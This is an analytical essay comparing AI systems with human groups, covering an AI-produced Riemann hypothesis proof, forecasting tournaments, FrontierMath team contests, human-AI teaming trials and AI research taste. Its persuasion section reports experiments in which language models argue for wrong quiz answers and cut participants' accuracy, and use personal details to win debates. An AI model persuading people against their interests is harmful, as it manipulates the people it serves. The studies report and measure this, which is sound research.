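A volunteer project called rh-trim tried to remove it. The project found that the final argument needs only 6.6% of the code and that the rest builds tools, many of them established theories that nobody had yet added to mathlib. Automatically deleting unused code removed at most 8%, and the reduced version never compiled. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published a version of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of about 300,000. IT之家's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that they replaced each definition with its full content, which turned the proof into one long, flat argument. They could then spot repetition spread across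 many files, simplify it and pack the result into definitions again. Some parts needed completely new arguments. Claude wrote all the code, and the people mostly supplied direction and advice.

This comes close to a contest between a crowd and an AI system, since more than a hundred volunteers were working on the original code at the time. But the comparison is imperfect because the volunteers' main tool only deleted unused code, while Claude was allowed to rewrite everything and had Anthropic's computing budget. One outsider said he had completed about 70% of his own short version, in 35,000 lines, using an OpenAI model on a $100 subscription. So the advantage seems to have come from AI models in general, which people outside Anthropic also had.

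### Wide search, old techniques or new ideas

Even the short version is far too long for a blind search to have found. Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, compares Alpöge to someone who found the right volume in a library of all possible books. The comparison fits the question of who deserves credit, but it leaves out the most remarkable fact, that Claude and Alpöge knew roughly where to look.

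The quasi-Riemann proof, which came with a 199-page paper written by AI, is the year's clearest case of recombination. Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford told Hindustan Times that it uses many things people had "toyed with" but lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together. A specialist may know ten techniques without ever holding all ten in mind at once. Sotala expected greater mental capacity to be one of machines' advantages, as did Genewein and colleagues.

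Keating's first impression was that the Riemann proof uses "completely different ingredients", and he called it several orders of magnitude more shocking. But Alpöge's timeline starts with OpenAI's Stepanov determinant, and he describes his argument as a descendant of Stepanov's, so the two proofs may have more in common than Keating first thought. Maynard thought it was too early to say how much of the proof was a conceptual breakthrough and how much came from existing techniques.

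Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has since explained the main argument in 15 steps, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*. The argument connects the primes with elliptic curves and theta functions, and one of its central ideas is to construct objects that are highly divisible but also small. These two properties conflict. For example, a whole number divisible by 2²⁰ is either zero or at least 1,048,576 in size, so proving that it is smaller than a million proves that it is zero. Mathematicians have long used this kind of conflict in other problems. The new part seems to be a way of producing enough divisibility to reach the exponent ½ in the Riemann hypothesis.

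In March, Terence Tao had said that mathematicians prize the hypothesis because they are fairly sure a proof needs either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Rubinstein's account fits a new connection better. There is also some evidence that the method works elsewhere, which strengthens the case that it is a new strategy. On 29 November the company Axiom Math announced that it had extended the proof to the zeta functions of two large families of number systems, relying on three theorems that it cited but did not prove in Lean.

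Alpöge thinks the hypothesis "should be easy" and that most of his argument will prove unnecessary. If so, mathematicians overlooked an accessible route for decades, and the achievement was mostly finding a good combination that nobody had tried. If the short proof can't be simplified much further, it probably contains more that is new. The proof shrank from 17 million lines to 76,000 in five days, which supports Alpöge's view so far, though much of what was cut was clutter rather than mathematics.

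The other results are harder to classify. The unit distance and Hirsch solutions are disproofs, which are usually weaker evidence of new strategies than general proofs. Buckmaster and Alpöge's work on fluids continued a human research programme, so it largely extended known methods. The linear programming algorithm and the Aaronson–Ambainis proof show that AI can also establish general claims, but it isn't clear how original their strategies are without comparing each proof with earlier attempts.

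Some mathematicians care less about originality than about what people can learn from a proof. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University objected that the Riemann proof doesn't explain why the hypothesis is true, while Maynard thought it could become one of the greatest results in mathematics once people understand it, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. In The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, Tao compares the work to strip-mining, which takes all the fruits and leaves the landscape barren. This criticism has weakened somewhat since the shorter versions appeared. Rubinstein has published a 265-page account that is still incomplete, and Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that Fields medallists are starting to understand the proof.

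### Masullo's 940 pages and the effort of the field

Mathematicians had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years, but that doesn't establish that AI has overtaken the whole field, because it doesn't show what they could have done in a large, organised effort. *The Riemann Hypothesis* (Connes, February 2026) surveys the approaches they had tried. Many experts spent little time on the problem directly because they saw no promising way to attack it, and nobody had ever organised anything like the effort assumed when AI is compared with humans working collectively.

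Alessandro Masullo may have come close to proving the generalised hypothesis by himself. He began working on it in the first year of his doctorate at Stanford and continued for almost 12 years without AI. He was planning to spend another year on his manuscript when Alpöge announced his proof. The Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Masullo's 940-page draft a few hours later, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok*. The draft covers a wider family of functions than Alpöge's proof and derives the positions of the zeros from a formula that links them to arithmetic data.

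The draft is unfinished. On page 522 Masullo left himself a note to state and prove the main theorems about the zeros. Within about eight hours of its release, several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models. According to Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, Masullo's former supervisor, Brian Conrad, had been reading drafts for months and considered the proof credible and free of major gaps. Conrad knows the manuscript better than anyone except Masullo, but he also had reason to hope the proof was right and could have missed a fatal gap.

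If mathematicians can repair Masullo's draft, one person could have proved the hypothesis in about 13 years. A well-coordinated field would then very probably have proved it in ten, and AI's advantage on this problem would be speed. Claude's six weeks is more than 100 times faster than 13 years, not counting the time and computing that went into training it. If the draft can't be repaired, people may have been much further from a proof, which would strengthen the case that AI can do things a field cannot. The draft is therefore one of the most useful pieces of evidence for comparing AI with a field of mathematicians, and it would be worth checking thoroughly even though the hypothesis is no longer open.

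### What Alpöge added

Claude had the benefit of the field's earlier work, including Stepanov's proof, the theory of theta lifts and thousands of other papers, but this is fair because a group of human experts would have had most of it too. Alpöge's guidance is a bigger problem for any claim that AI has surpassed the field by itself. Steven Strogatz of Cornell University compared Alpöge to a skilful jockey and Claude to a very fast horse, and thought Alpöge had clearly played a central role in choosing which ideas to explore.

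Claude produced a partial result in August with almost no mathematical guidance, and a complete proof in October with Alpöge's guidance. The comparison is rough because by October Claude may have been a newer version with more computing power, and OpenAI had published the Stepanov determinant. To isolate Alpöge's contribution, Anthropic could run the October model several times with the same budget, with and without the two ideas he started from. If the model found a proof just as often without them, it would pass something like the redundancy test on this problem.

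AI companies also gave each other hints. OpenAI started its September run amid rumours that Anthropic was about to solve a Millennium problem, and Alpöge wrote that OpenAI's earlier work had convinced him that the Navier–Stokes problem would be solved. These hints may have helped the companies decide which problems were worth millions of dollars in computing, much as the hint about Nikodym sets helped AlphaEvolve.

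People did more on some of the other problems and less on others. Physical Superintelligence's system found its proof in less than three days, so people had little time to guide it in detail. But people had chosen that problem, and people had posed all of the problems.

### The missing denominator

A company can attempt thousands of problems and announce only the ones its model solves. OpenAI's 706 results would represent a success rate of 71% if it had tried 1,000 problems, but only 0.7% if it had tried 100,000. The older systems h1 and AlphaProof Nexus solved 3.4% and 2.5% of the open problems they attempted. At those rates, 706 successes would take about 21,000 to 28,000 attempts.

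The number of results is also a poor measure of their importance. Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis* gives a deliberately simple example of how a machine could inflate the count. The square of any number divisible by 2 is divisible by 4, the square of any number divisible by 3 is divisible by 9, and so on, so an AI system could announce a new theorem for every whole number without having a new idea. OpenAI's release clearly wasn't all of this kind, since it included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, but a count gives that proof the same weight as the least interesting of the 706 results.

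Some failures are public, such as Claude's 650 unsuccessful ideas in August. Outside pure mathematics, an OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process) without producing a realistic quantum theory of gravity, according to Defector. These cases became known because somebody chose to describe them, so they can't be used to estimate how often the systems fail.

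After AI's earlier successes, a sceptic could reasonably ask whether it was solving only the famous problems that happened to be easy for it. The Riemann hypothesis is less open to this objection than the year's other results, because people had for decades named it as the problem that would show AI had become exceptionally capable. Bostrom used it as an example in *Superintelligence*. Solving a problem chosen in advance is much stronger evidence of capability than solving whichever one turns out to be easy, although the Riemann hypothesis is still a single problem in number theory.

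### Forecasts of 2035, 2050 and one in 2,000

Most people who made forecasts about the Riemann hypothesis expected it to stay unsolved for much longer. The table shows several predictions, most of which thezvi collected.

| When | Who | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Matt Schwartz, against Daniel Litt | An even bet that there would be a proof by the end of 2026 |
| July 2026 | Metaculus, a forecasting site | A proof in the 2040s |
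| October 2026 | Terence Tao | Beyond current AI, "maybe 2050" |
| A week before the proof | Metaculus | A proof in 2035 |
| Shortly before the announcement | Claude | A 0.05% chance within 40 days |

Understanding AI reports that superforecasters interviewed by the Forecasting Research Institute also gave only a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026. One event can't refute a 10% forecast. Claude's figure was one in 2,000, and it had called any estimate above one in 200 badly miscalibrated. It later decided that its biggest mistake was failing to notice that the question itself was evidence, since someone who asks about a proof within 40 days may already have heard of one.

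Almost all the errors were in the same direction, but they weren't independent. Tao and most of the others probably reasoned from how long people had failed to solve the problem, which turned out to be a poor guide to how long AI would take. The exceptions don't show that the result was easy to foresee. In July a writer called Myk published a half-joking story in which the hypothesis is resolved on 21 November 2026, the day the Lean community certified the proof, but the story also has an AI overturn Gödel's theorem in February 2027.

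After the proof, the price of a bet that someone will settle whether P equals NP before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50% within a week. thezvi considers this an overreaction, but he thinks 5% was too low.

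## Experiments that set AI against groups of people

Nobody knows how Claude compares with a group of mathematicians working together on the Riemann hypothesis for ten years, because mathematicians never organised such an attempt. Experiments allow a more direct comparison, because people and AI systems attempt the same task under known conditions. The human groups are much smaller than a research field, usually fewer than a dozen people, but the results show how much people gain by pooling their work and whether they can still improve on what an AI system does alone.

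### When extra people help

Suppose each of 300 people independently has a 1% chance of solving a problem. The chance that they all fail is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the group has about a 95% chance of solving it. But if the problem requires an idea that no member could have, the group has no chance of solving it, however large it is.

Most sets of hard problems probably contain some of each kind, so individual success rates are a poor guide to what a group can do. If half the problems in a set are beyond everyone and each person has a 2% chance of solving each of the others, a typical person still solves 1% of the set, but 300 people together now solve only about half of it, and 3,000 would do hardly any better. A machine that solved 60% of the set would beat a group of any size.

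The calculation also assumes that the group recognises a correct solution when somebody finds one. If three people have the right answer and 297 are confident of a wrong one, the right answer will lose any vote. Lean solves this problem for formal proofs, but in most work the three would have to convince the others.

Patrick Laughlin and colleagues (2006) studied a puzzle whose correct answers are easy to demonstrate. The letters A to J stand for the digits 0 to 9 in an unknown order, and players work out the code by proposing sums and seeing the results in letters. Groups of three, four or five students did better than the best of the same number of students working alone. Pairs only matched the better of two students working alone, and groups of five did no better than groups of three.

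Anita Woolley and colleagues (2010) tested whether some groups do better than others across many kinds of task, as some people do across intelligence tests. They gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, tasks including puzzles, brainstorming and negotiation. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and a single statistical factor explained over 40% of the differences between groups. This collective intelligence factor correlated only weakly with the members' average intelligence (about 0.15) and with that of the most intelligent member (about 0.19). Groups scored higher if their members shared speaking turns more equally and were better at judging emotions from photographs of eyes.

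Later tests gave conflicting results. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta (2017) ran three studies with 312 people and found that individual IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson (2017) reanalysed earlier data and found only weak support for a general factor. Christoph Riedl, Woolley and colleagues (2021) combined 22 studies with 1,356 groups. They found the factor again and concluded that how a group works together predicts its performance better than its members' skills do.

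If Riedl and colleagues are right, most groups perform well below what their members could achieve with better organisation. The collective baseline assumes good coordination, so it would be even further above what ordinary teams achieve in experiments. But the groups in these studies were too small to show how well 20,000 people could coordinate.

### Eight teams against o4-mini

FrontierMath has about 300 mathematics questions, ranging from advanced undergraduate problems to some that Fields medallists find challenging. In 2025 Epoch AI held a competition at MIT to see how well people would do on it. Its report, *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*, says that about 40 exceptional undergraduates and subject experts formed eight teams of four or five. Each team had four and a half hours for 23 questions. They could search the internet and write code, but couldn't use generative AI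 or ask anyone outside the team.

Seven questions were accessible to a strong undergraduate, and 16 needed specialist knowledge of topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics or number theory. AI models already had far more mathematical knowledge than any one person, and Epoch AI wanted to test reasoning, so it chose topics that suited the participants. The winning team received $1,000.

| | Share of the 23 questions solved |
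|---|---|
| Individual teams | Mostly 13% to 26% |
| Average team | 19% |
| OpenAI's o4-mini-medium | 22% |
| All eight teams pooled | 35% |

The pooled score counts a question as solved if at least one team solved it. If every team had had an independent 19% chance on every question, the eight teams would have solved about 81% of them. But their roughly 35 correct answers covered only eight questions. No team solved any of the other 15, so adding more teams of the same kind would probably have raised the score only slowly.

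o4-mini answered five questions correctly, each of which at least one team also solved. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the same five. The teams together solved three more that neither model solved. On these questions, o4-mini therefore clearly failed the redundancy test, which measures whether adding a group of people improves a system's results.

The human teams' average score is probably too low, because no team had experts in all four specialist areas. The pooled score is too generous, because people had up to eight attempts at each question and the model had only one. Epoch AI estimates that a fair human score for the competition would be 20% to 30%.

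Research-level questions also made up 70% of the competition, compared with 40% of the full benchmark. Correcting for this raises the average team's score to about 30% and the pooled score to 52%. But the same correction predicts that o4-mini would score 37% on the full benchmark, where it actually scored 19%, so the corrected human scores may also be much too high.

The human teams also had limited time. The model took 5 to 20 minutes per question. A team that worked on one question at a time would have had under 12 minutes for each, although members could divide the questions between them. Participants who answered a survey afterwards had spent about 40 minutes on their favourite question, and might have solved more with a week.

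Models have since far exceeded these scores, so a new contest would need harder questions. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the three tiers that the competition drew on, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 97.6% on a harder fourth tier.

### Forecasting tournaments

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that chess is unusual in how much room machines have to improve on people. They think people are already close to the limit of possible performance in many other areas, because the remaining errors come from chance. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially people working in teams with simple automated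 tools. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, the most accurate participants in earlier tournaments. It measures error with a Brier score that runs from 0 to 1, half the range of the score Sotala used. In late 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* put superforecasters at 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, at 0.101. Models were improving by about 0.016 a year, so the institute expected them to catch up in late 2026.

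AI systems caught up slightly earlier than expected. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines forecasts from several models. It ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites, which often require judgement about one-off events. On questions generated automatically from data series such as share prices, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters in preliminary results.

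"Indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". If Google DeepMind's system were as accurate as the superforecasters, it would fall at least this far behind by chance about 14% of the time. That isn't unusual enough to rule out equality, but a slightly less accurate system could easily produce the same result.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human forecasts all date from July 2024 and came from people who worked mostly alone and had little chance to update them. The institute has to estimate statistically how these forecasters would have done on later questions. Superforecasters normally discuss and revise their forecasts, and teams beat individuals in the tournament that Sotala analysed.

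Some systems may also be copying market prices. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown. When a system repeats a market price, its accuracy comes partly from the combined judgement of the people who trade in that market.

In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, a superforecaster pointed out that with enough submissions, one will eventually pass the human mark by luck. If a slightly inferior system had a 5% chance of passing each time, there would be an 87% chance that at least one of 40 independent submissions passed. Luck is a less plausible explanation when 17 submissions pass at once, although many of them probably rely on similar models.

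Metaculus runs a contest that avoids the problem of old human forecasts. Ten of its professional forecasters, called Pros, and AI programs, called bots, answer the same new questions, and the bots can't see the Pros' answers. Metaculus combines the ten Pros' forecasts into one and does the same for ten leading bots, taking the median for yes-or-no questions. A head-to-head score then compares the probabilities the two sides assigned to the actual outcome. If the Pros gave that outcome an 80% chance and the bots gave it 65%, the bots would score about −21.

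| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The 2026 gaps are too small to distinguish from chance. Metaculus gives a 95% confidence interval of −4.87 to 2.37 for the spring gap, based on 99 questions. The Pros did better on 64% of those questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. In the summer contest, the top four individuals were all Pros, but Pros took only six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

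Good Judgment also cited Metaculus as evidence that the Pros win "by a large margin". That fits most earlier seasons, but not those of 2026.

AI has done even better in an open competition. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, AI systems came first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup that ended in September 2026. The developer of the winning system spent less than 150 hours and about $2,000 on it. The human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best, and the cup covered only four months. Some forecasters think people still have an advantage when forecasting years ahead, but capable AI forecasters haven't existed long enough to test this properly.

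People also seem to have an advantage on conditional questions, such as how a Democratic victory in the next election would change the chance of a stock market crash. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI systems did much worse on such questions than on ordinary ones. Experts there thought in late 2026 that the systems were still behind top superforecasters.

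Narayanan and Kapoor's forecasting prediction is barely holding so far, since AI systems have matched a team of trained people but haven't clearly passed it. The AI systems are much cheaper. A forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, whereas one AI company charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. The human forecasters may also be getting some help from AI, since they now use it for research. The next few seasons should be more informative. If people are close to the limit, the bots' scores should level off near the Pros'. If the bots keep improving at anything like their recent rate, they will soon be well ahead.

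### Chance and missing data

Even a perfect forecaster has some error. Suppose the best possible estimate of an event's probability is 70%. On ForecastBench's scale, a forecaster who always says 70% for such events has an average error of 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. One who always says 60% has an average error of 0.22. Although the second forecaster's estimates are all ten percentage points too low, the scores differ by only 0.01, and detecting that difference reliably would take several hundred questions.

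A small gap in scores can therefore hide a real difference in knowledge. A bettor who is only slightly more accurate than the market can profit by betting many times. Hindustan Times reports that FutureSearch, whose AI came fifth in the Metaculus Cup, had made 6% on a $100,000 portfolio since June by betting against prices that differed from its AI's forecasts. That is a short record from a single company, so luck may explain it.

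Nobody knows how accurate forecasts of most political events could become. Chaos limits weather forecasts to about two weeks, but no one has calculated a comparable limit for elections or wars. If AI forecasters that use different methods improve for several more years and then level off at similar scores, that would be some evidence of where the limit lies.

Missing data can limit accuracy even when chance plays no part. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski give the example of a poll from May 2024. Fewer than 1.4% of the people contacted answered, and 54.4% of those who did supported Donald Trump. His true support could have been anywhere from 0.7%, if none of the others supported him, to 99.4%, if they all did. Contacting ten times as many people wouldn't narrow this range if the response rate stayed the same.

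Pollsters get a single figure by assuming that people who don't answer have the same views as similar people who do. Dominitz and Manski prefer weaker assumptions that are easier to defend. For example, if support among people who didn't answer was within five percentage points of support among those who did, Trump's true support was between about 49.5% and 59.3%. That range is much narrower, but it still includes figures below 50%, so he may not have had a majority.

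The same problem affects any comparison of treatments or policies. A doctor can see how a patient did on one drug but never how the same patient would have done on another. An ideal randomised trial solves this for the group's average outcome, but in real trials people drop out or don't take the drug they were assigned. Conditional forecasts are hard for a similar reason. Once one party has won an election, nobody can observe how the economy would have done under the other, so an AI has no record of correct answers to learn from.

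Dominitz and Manski conclude that current AI is not on course to beat people at handling missing data. They found that machine-learning researchers mostly fill the gaps by assuming that the missing cases resemble the observed ones. They saw no researchers using Dominitz and Manski's own approach, which is to report a range. They allow that some future form of AI might find a better method that people can't yet imagine.

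Dominitz and Manski's argument is strongest as a limit on what anyone can conclude from a fixed set of data. Even a very intelligent system cannot recover the views of people who never answered from that data alone. But a capable system could look for other data, such as earlier election results, or design a follow-up survey of people who ignored the first one. It could also apply their published methods. Common practice in machine learning is therefore weak evidence about how well a future system would choose its assumptions.

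### Persuasion in text conversations

For persuasion, the closest test of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is an experiment by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, reported in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025). Participants could earn a bonus for answering quiz questions correctly. As they answered, they exchanged messages with a persuader, either another person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, who might argue for the right answer or a wrong one. Human persuaders could also earn a bonus for convincing participants.

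When Claude argued for an answer, participants chose it 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% when a human persuader did. When the persuaders argued for wrong answers, Claude reduced participants' accuracy by about 15 percentage points and people reduced it by about 8. Participants lost money by following this advice, so Claude was better than people at getting them to act against their own interests, at least when small sums were at stake.

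Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4 with human debaters in short online debates involving 900 participants. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation, it was more persuasive than a human debater 64% of the time, excluding ties. Without those facts, it had no clear advantage.

Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) ran much larger experiments, in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 language models. A conversation changed people's views 41% to 52% more than a written message by the same model. Extra training for persuasion increased a model's effect by up to 51%, and better instructions increased it by up to 27%. Tailoring arguments to the individual made little difference, unlike in the debates with GPT-4. The most persuasive models used many factual claims, but changes that made models more persuasive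 also tended to make those claims less accurate.

These gains suggest that the original models were much less persuasive than it is possible to be. Ordinary people probably are too, since those models did about as well as they did in some other studies. But strongly held opinions moved only a little. When Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) had Americans discuss the 2024 presidential election with a chatbot that supported Kamala Harris, likely Trump voters moved about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. Similar experiments in Canada and Poland moved voters who supported the other side by about ten points.

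The human persuaders in the quiz and the debates were ordinary online participants, so the results don't show whether AI would out-persuade teams of trained people. The format also favoured AI, which can produce a detailed reply in seconds. Participants had agreed to read the messages, whereas a campaign has to get people's attention first. A fairer test would give a team of experienced fundraisers or negotiators time to prepare their facts, let them confer during each conversation, and measure how much money people actually gave up. If most of AI's advantage comes from supplying more facts, good preparation might remove much of it.

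### Do people improve on AI alone?

A system can match a group of people and still benefit from working with them. Suppose the best possible estimate for an event is 70%, and an AI forecasts 60% while a team of people forecasts 80%. They are equally accurate, but their average is exactly right. Metaculus's bots have caught up with its Pros, but the Pros might still add a good deal of accuracy. Metaculus could test whether the Pros are redundant by averaging their existing forecasts with the bots' and checking whether the average beats the bots alone.

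Most trials have tested a simpler arrangement, in which one person sees an AI's answer and then decides. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined 106 such experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone.

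The result depended on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both. When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse. Two of the experiments show the difference:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

People who were good at recognising birds could also tell when to trust the AI. With the hotel reviews, people were hardly better than a coin toss. They could have scored 73% by always accepting the AI's answer, but they overruled it too often when it was right.

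Even where people made the result worse, the AI didn't necessarily pass the redundancy test. That test is whether a well-organised group could improve the result, whereas these trials mostly show how well individuals decide when to defer. Most of the experiments also involved choosing between given answers. When people and AI created something together, such as text, the combinations did slightly better on average than either alone, but there were too few of these studies to be sure.

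Later medical trials also found that people using a language model did worse than the model alone. Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. Doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 76%, doctors without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored about 90%. Andrew Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 members of the public descriptions of medical situations. The language models alone named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 35% of the time, no better than people who used whatever methods they normally would. Users often left out important details or failed to pick the right one of the model's suggestions.

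In a trial by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025), 776 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble developed ideas for real products. They worked alone or in pairs of one commercial and one technical specialist, with or without AI, and experts graded their proposals. Compared with a person working alone without AI, a pair without AI did 0.24 standard deviations better, a person with AI 0.37 better, and a pair with AI 0.39 better.

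In the trial, one person with AI did at least as well as two people without it, and adding a human partner to the person with AI hardly raised the average. However, pairs with AI were the most likely to produce proposals in the top tenth, which may matter more to a company that only needs one good product. The trial didn't test AI alone, so it can't show whether even one person was needed.

All these trials used models that are now old. A new trial would need at least three conditions: AI alone, a well-organised team alone, and the team with AI. It should also train the team to recognise the AI's typical mistakes. Without that training, a poor result for the team with AI might mean only that people didn't know when to step in.

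### Teams of AI agents

AI systems can also form groups. In June 2025 Anthropic described a research tool in which a lead agent divides a question among several others that search at the same time. On the company's own tests, the tool did 90% better than a single agent. One task was to list the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, which is easy to divide because each company can be looked up separately. But such systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, so some of the gain came from extra computation.

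In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Yubin Kim and colleagues (2025) gave single AI agents and teams of agents the same tools and comparable computing budgets. Across 180 combinations of models, tasks and types of team, the results depended heavily on the task. On financial analysis, a team with a coordinator did about 81% better than one agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the one before, every type of team did 39% to 70% worse than one agent. Agents in teams used part of their computing budget on messages to each other, which left less for the plan. Teams also tended to help less when a single agent was already fairly successful.

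Human groups face the same trade-off. An AI team can exchange messages much faster than people can, but its members may be less varied. The two models that Epoch AI compared with the MIT teams came from different companies but solved the same five questions, so pooling their answers would not have solved any more.

Metaculus found only a small benefit from combining bots. In spring 2026, the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while combinations of two to ten leading bots scored about −2 and larger combinations did worse. In the summer, the ten leading bots combined scored −0.26, but all 274 combined scored −12.08, because weaker forecasters pull a median away from the best estimate.

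## Meta-level ability: choosing problems and improving methods

People wrote the questions for FrontierMath and the forecasting tournaments, so the AI systems only had to answer them. Researchers also have to find problems, decide how much work each one deserves, and invent new methods when the old ones stop producing results. If people remain much better at this work, a system could beat any team at assigned tasks and still depend on researchers to tell it what to work on.

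### Five abilities that researchers can observe

Meta-level ability has several parts, and a system may be good at some and poor at others.

| Part | Example | What an observer can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Allocating effort | Dropping a failing experiment after two weeks instead of ten | Results per hour or per unit of computing |
| Judging ideas | Choosing one of 20 research proposals | How often the chosen ideas work |
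| Forming concepts | Recognising that many different faults have one cause | Whether other researchers reuse the concept |
| Designing algorithms | Finding a faster way to multiply matrices | Speed and accuracy on new cases |
| Improving the system itself | Changing how the next AI model learns | How quickly successive models improve |

*TastyBench*, a project to measure the research taste of language models, divides that taste into two levels. Strategic taste is choosing which problem to work on, and tactical taste is choosing how to approach it.

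A lead in these abilities could carry over to others. Suppose a laboratory has enough computers to test 100 ideas a year, and 2% of them work. If better judgement raises that to 6%, the laboratory gets six results a year instead of two, as though it had three times as many computers. *TastyBench* therefore treats taste as a multiplier on computing power. A better way of training AI models could improve the next model's search and strategy in every subject its training covers, whereas a new chess opening helps only with chess. Judgement doesn't transfer completely, though. Choosing a promising drug takes knowledge of chemistry as well as good research habits.

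### When each discovery lies further off than the last

Kruel, who argued that people with expert systems could match a machine, also questioned whether AI could keep improving itself. In *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, he compared intelligence to a searchlight for things nobody knows to look for. A brighter light reaches further, but the next discovery may also be further away. He thought genuinely new ideas depend on luck, for intelligent researchers as much as for evolution. Each improvement might also require so much computing power that a rational machine would do better to pursue its goals with the intelligence it already had.

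The usual reply is that progress depends on whether research ability rises faster than the difficulty of the next discovery. Suppose the first discovery takes a year and each discovery makes researchers 50% faster. The table compares two rates at which difficulty might rise.

| Discovery | Each is 25% harder than the last | Each is twice as hard as the last |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
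| Second | 10 months | 16 months |
| Fifth | 6 months | 38 months |
| Tenth | 2 months | 160 months |
| All ten together | 5 years | 50 years |

In the right-hand column, researchers take over 13 years to reach the tenth discovery, even though they are 38 times as fast by then as they were at the start. So Kruel is right that extra intelligence can bring smaller and smaller gains. In the middle column, the time between discoveries shrinks so quickly that even an endless series of them would be over within six years. Genewein and colleagues call this hyperbolic growth, and they expect that obstacles in any finite system would slow it long before it reached infinity, producing an S-shaped curve.

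The history of computer chips lies between the two cases. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020) estimated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. Companies still achieved each doubling in about two years by employing roughly 14% more researchers than for the one before. If AI did all the research, and each doubling made the AI more than 14% more productive, progress would speed up without any hiring.

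AI research itself seems to depend less on rare, lucky discoveries than Kruel supposed. According to Genewein and colleagues, the computation needed to match a leading image classifier of 2012 has fallen about threefold a year. Most of that fall came from many small changes, and relatively little from breakthroughs such as the transformer, the design behind modern language models. But the number of AI researchers has also grown a great deal, so improvements may still have become harder to find even though the yearly gain held steady.

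### Can models recognise a good research proposal?

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models can tell which of two research proposals is better. They started with 93 proposals by people in an Anthropic fellowship on AI safety and had Claude Opus 4.6 work out what questions could have led to them. They added some questions of their own, and the model then wrote 135 new proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

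At first the researchers agreed 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Agreement rose to 68% among judgements that someone held with strong confidence after the discussion. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only confident judgements in which one proposal scored at least two points higher than the other. This left 92 pairs, and they estimate that another researcher would agree with the recorded preference in 77% of them.

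Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, and no other model did clearly better than chance. Baig and colleagues found that Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer. Some of the models' errors had little to do with research. Swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, even though the instructions told them not to focus on this. Removing the question raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

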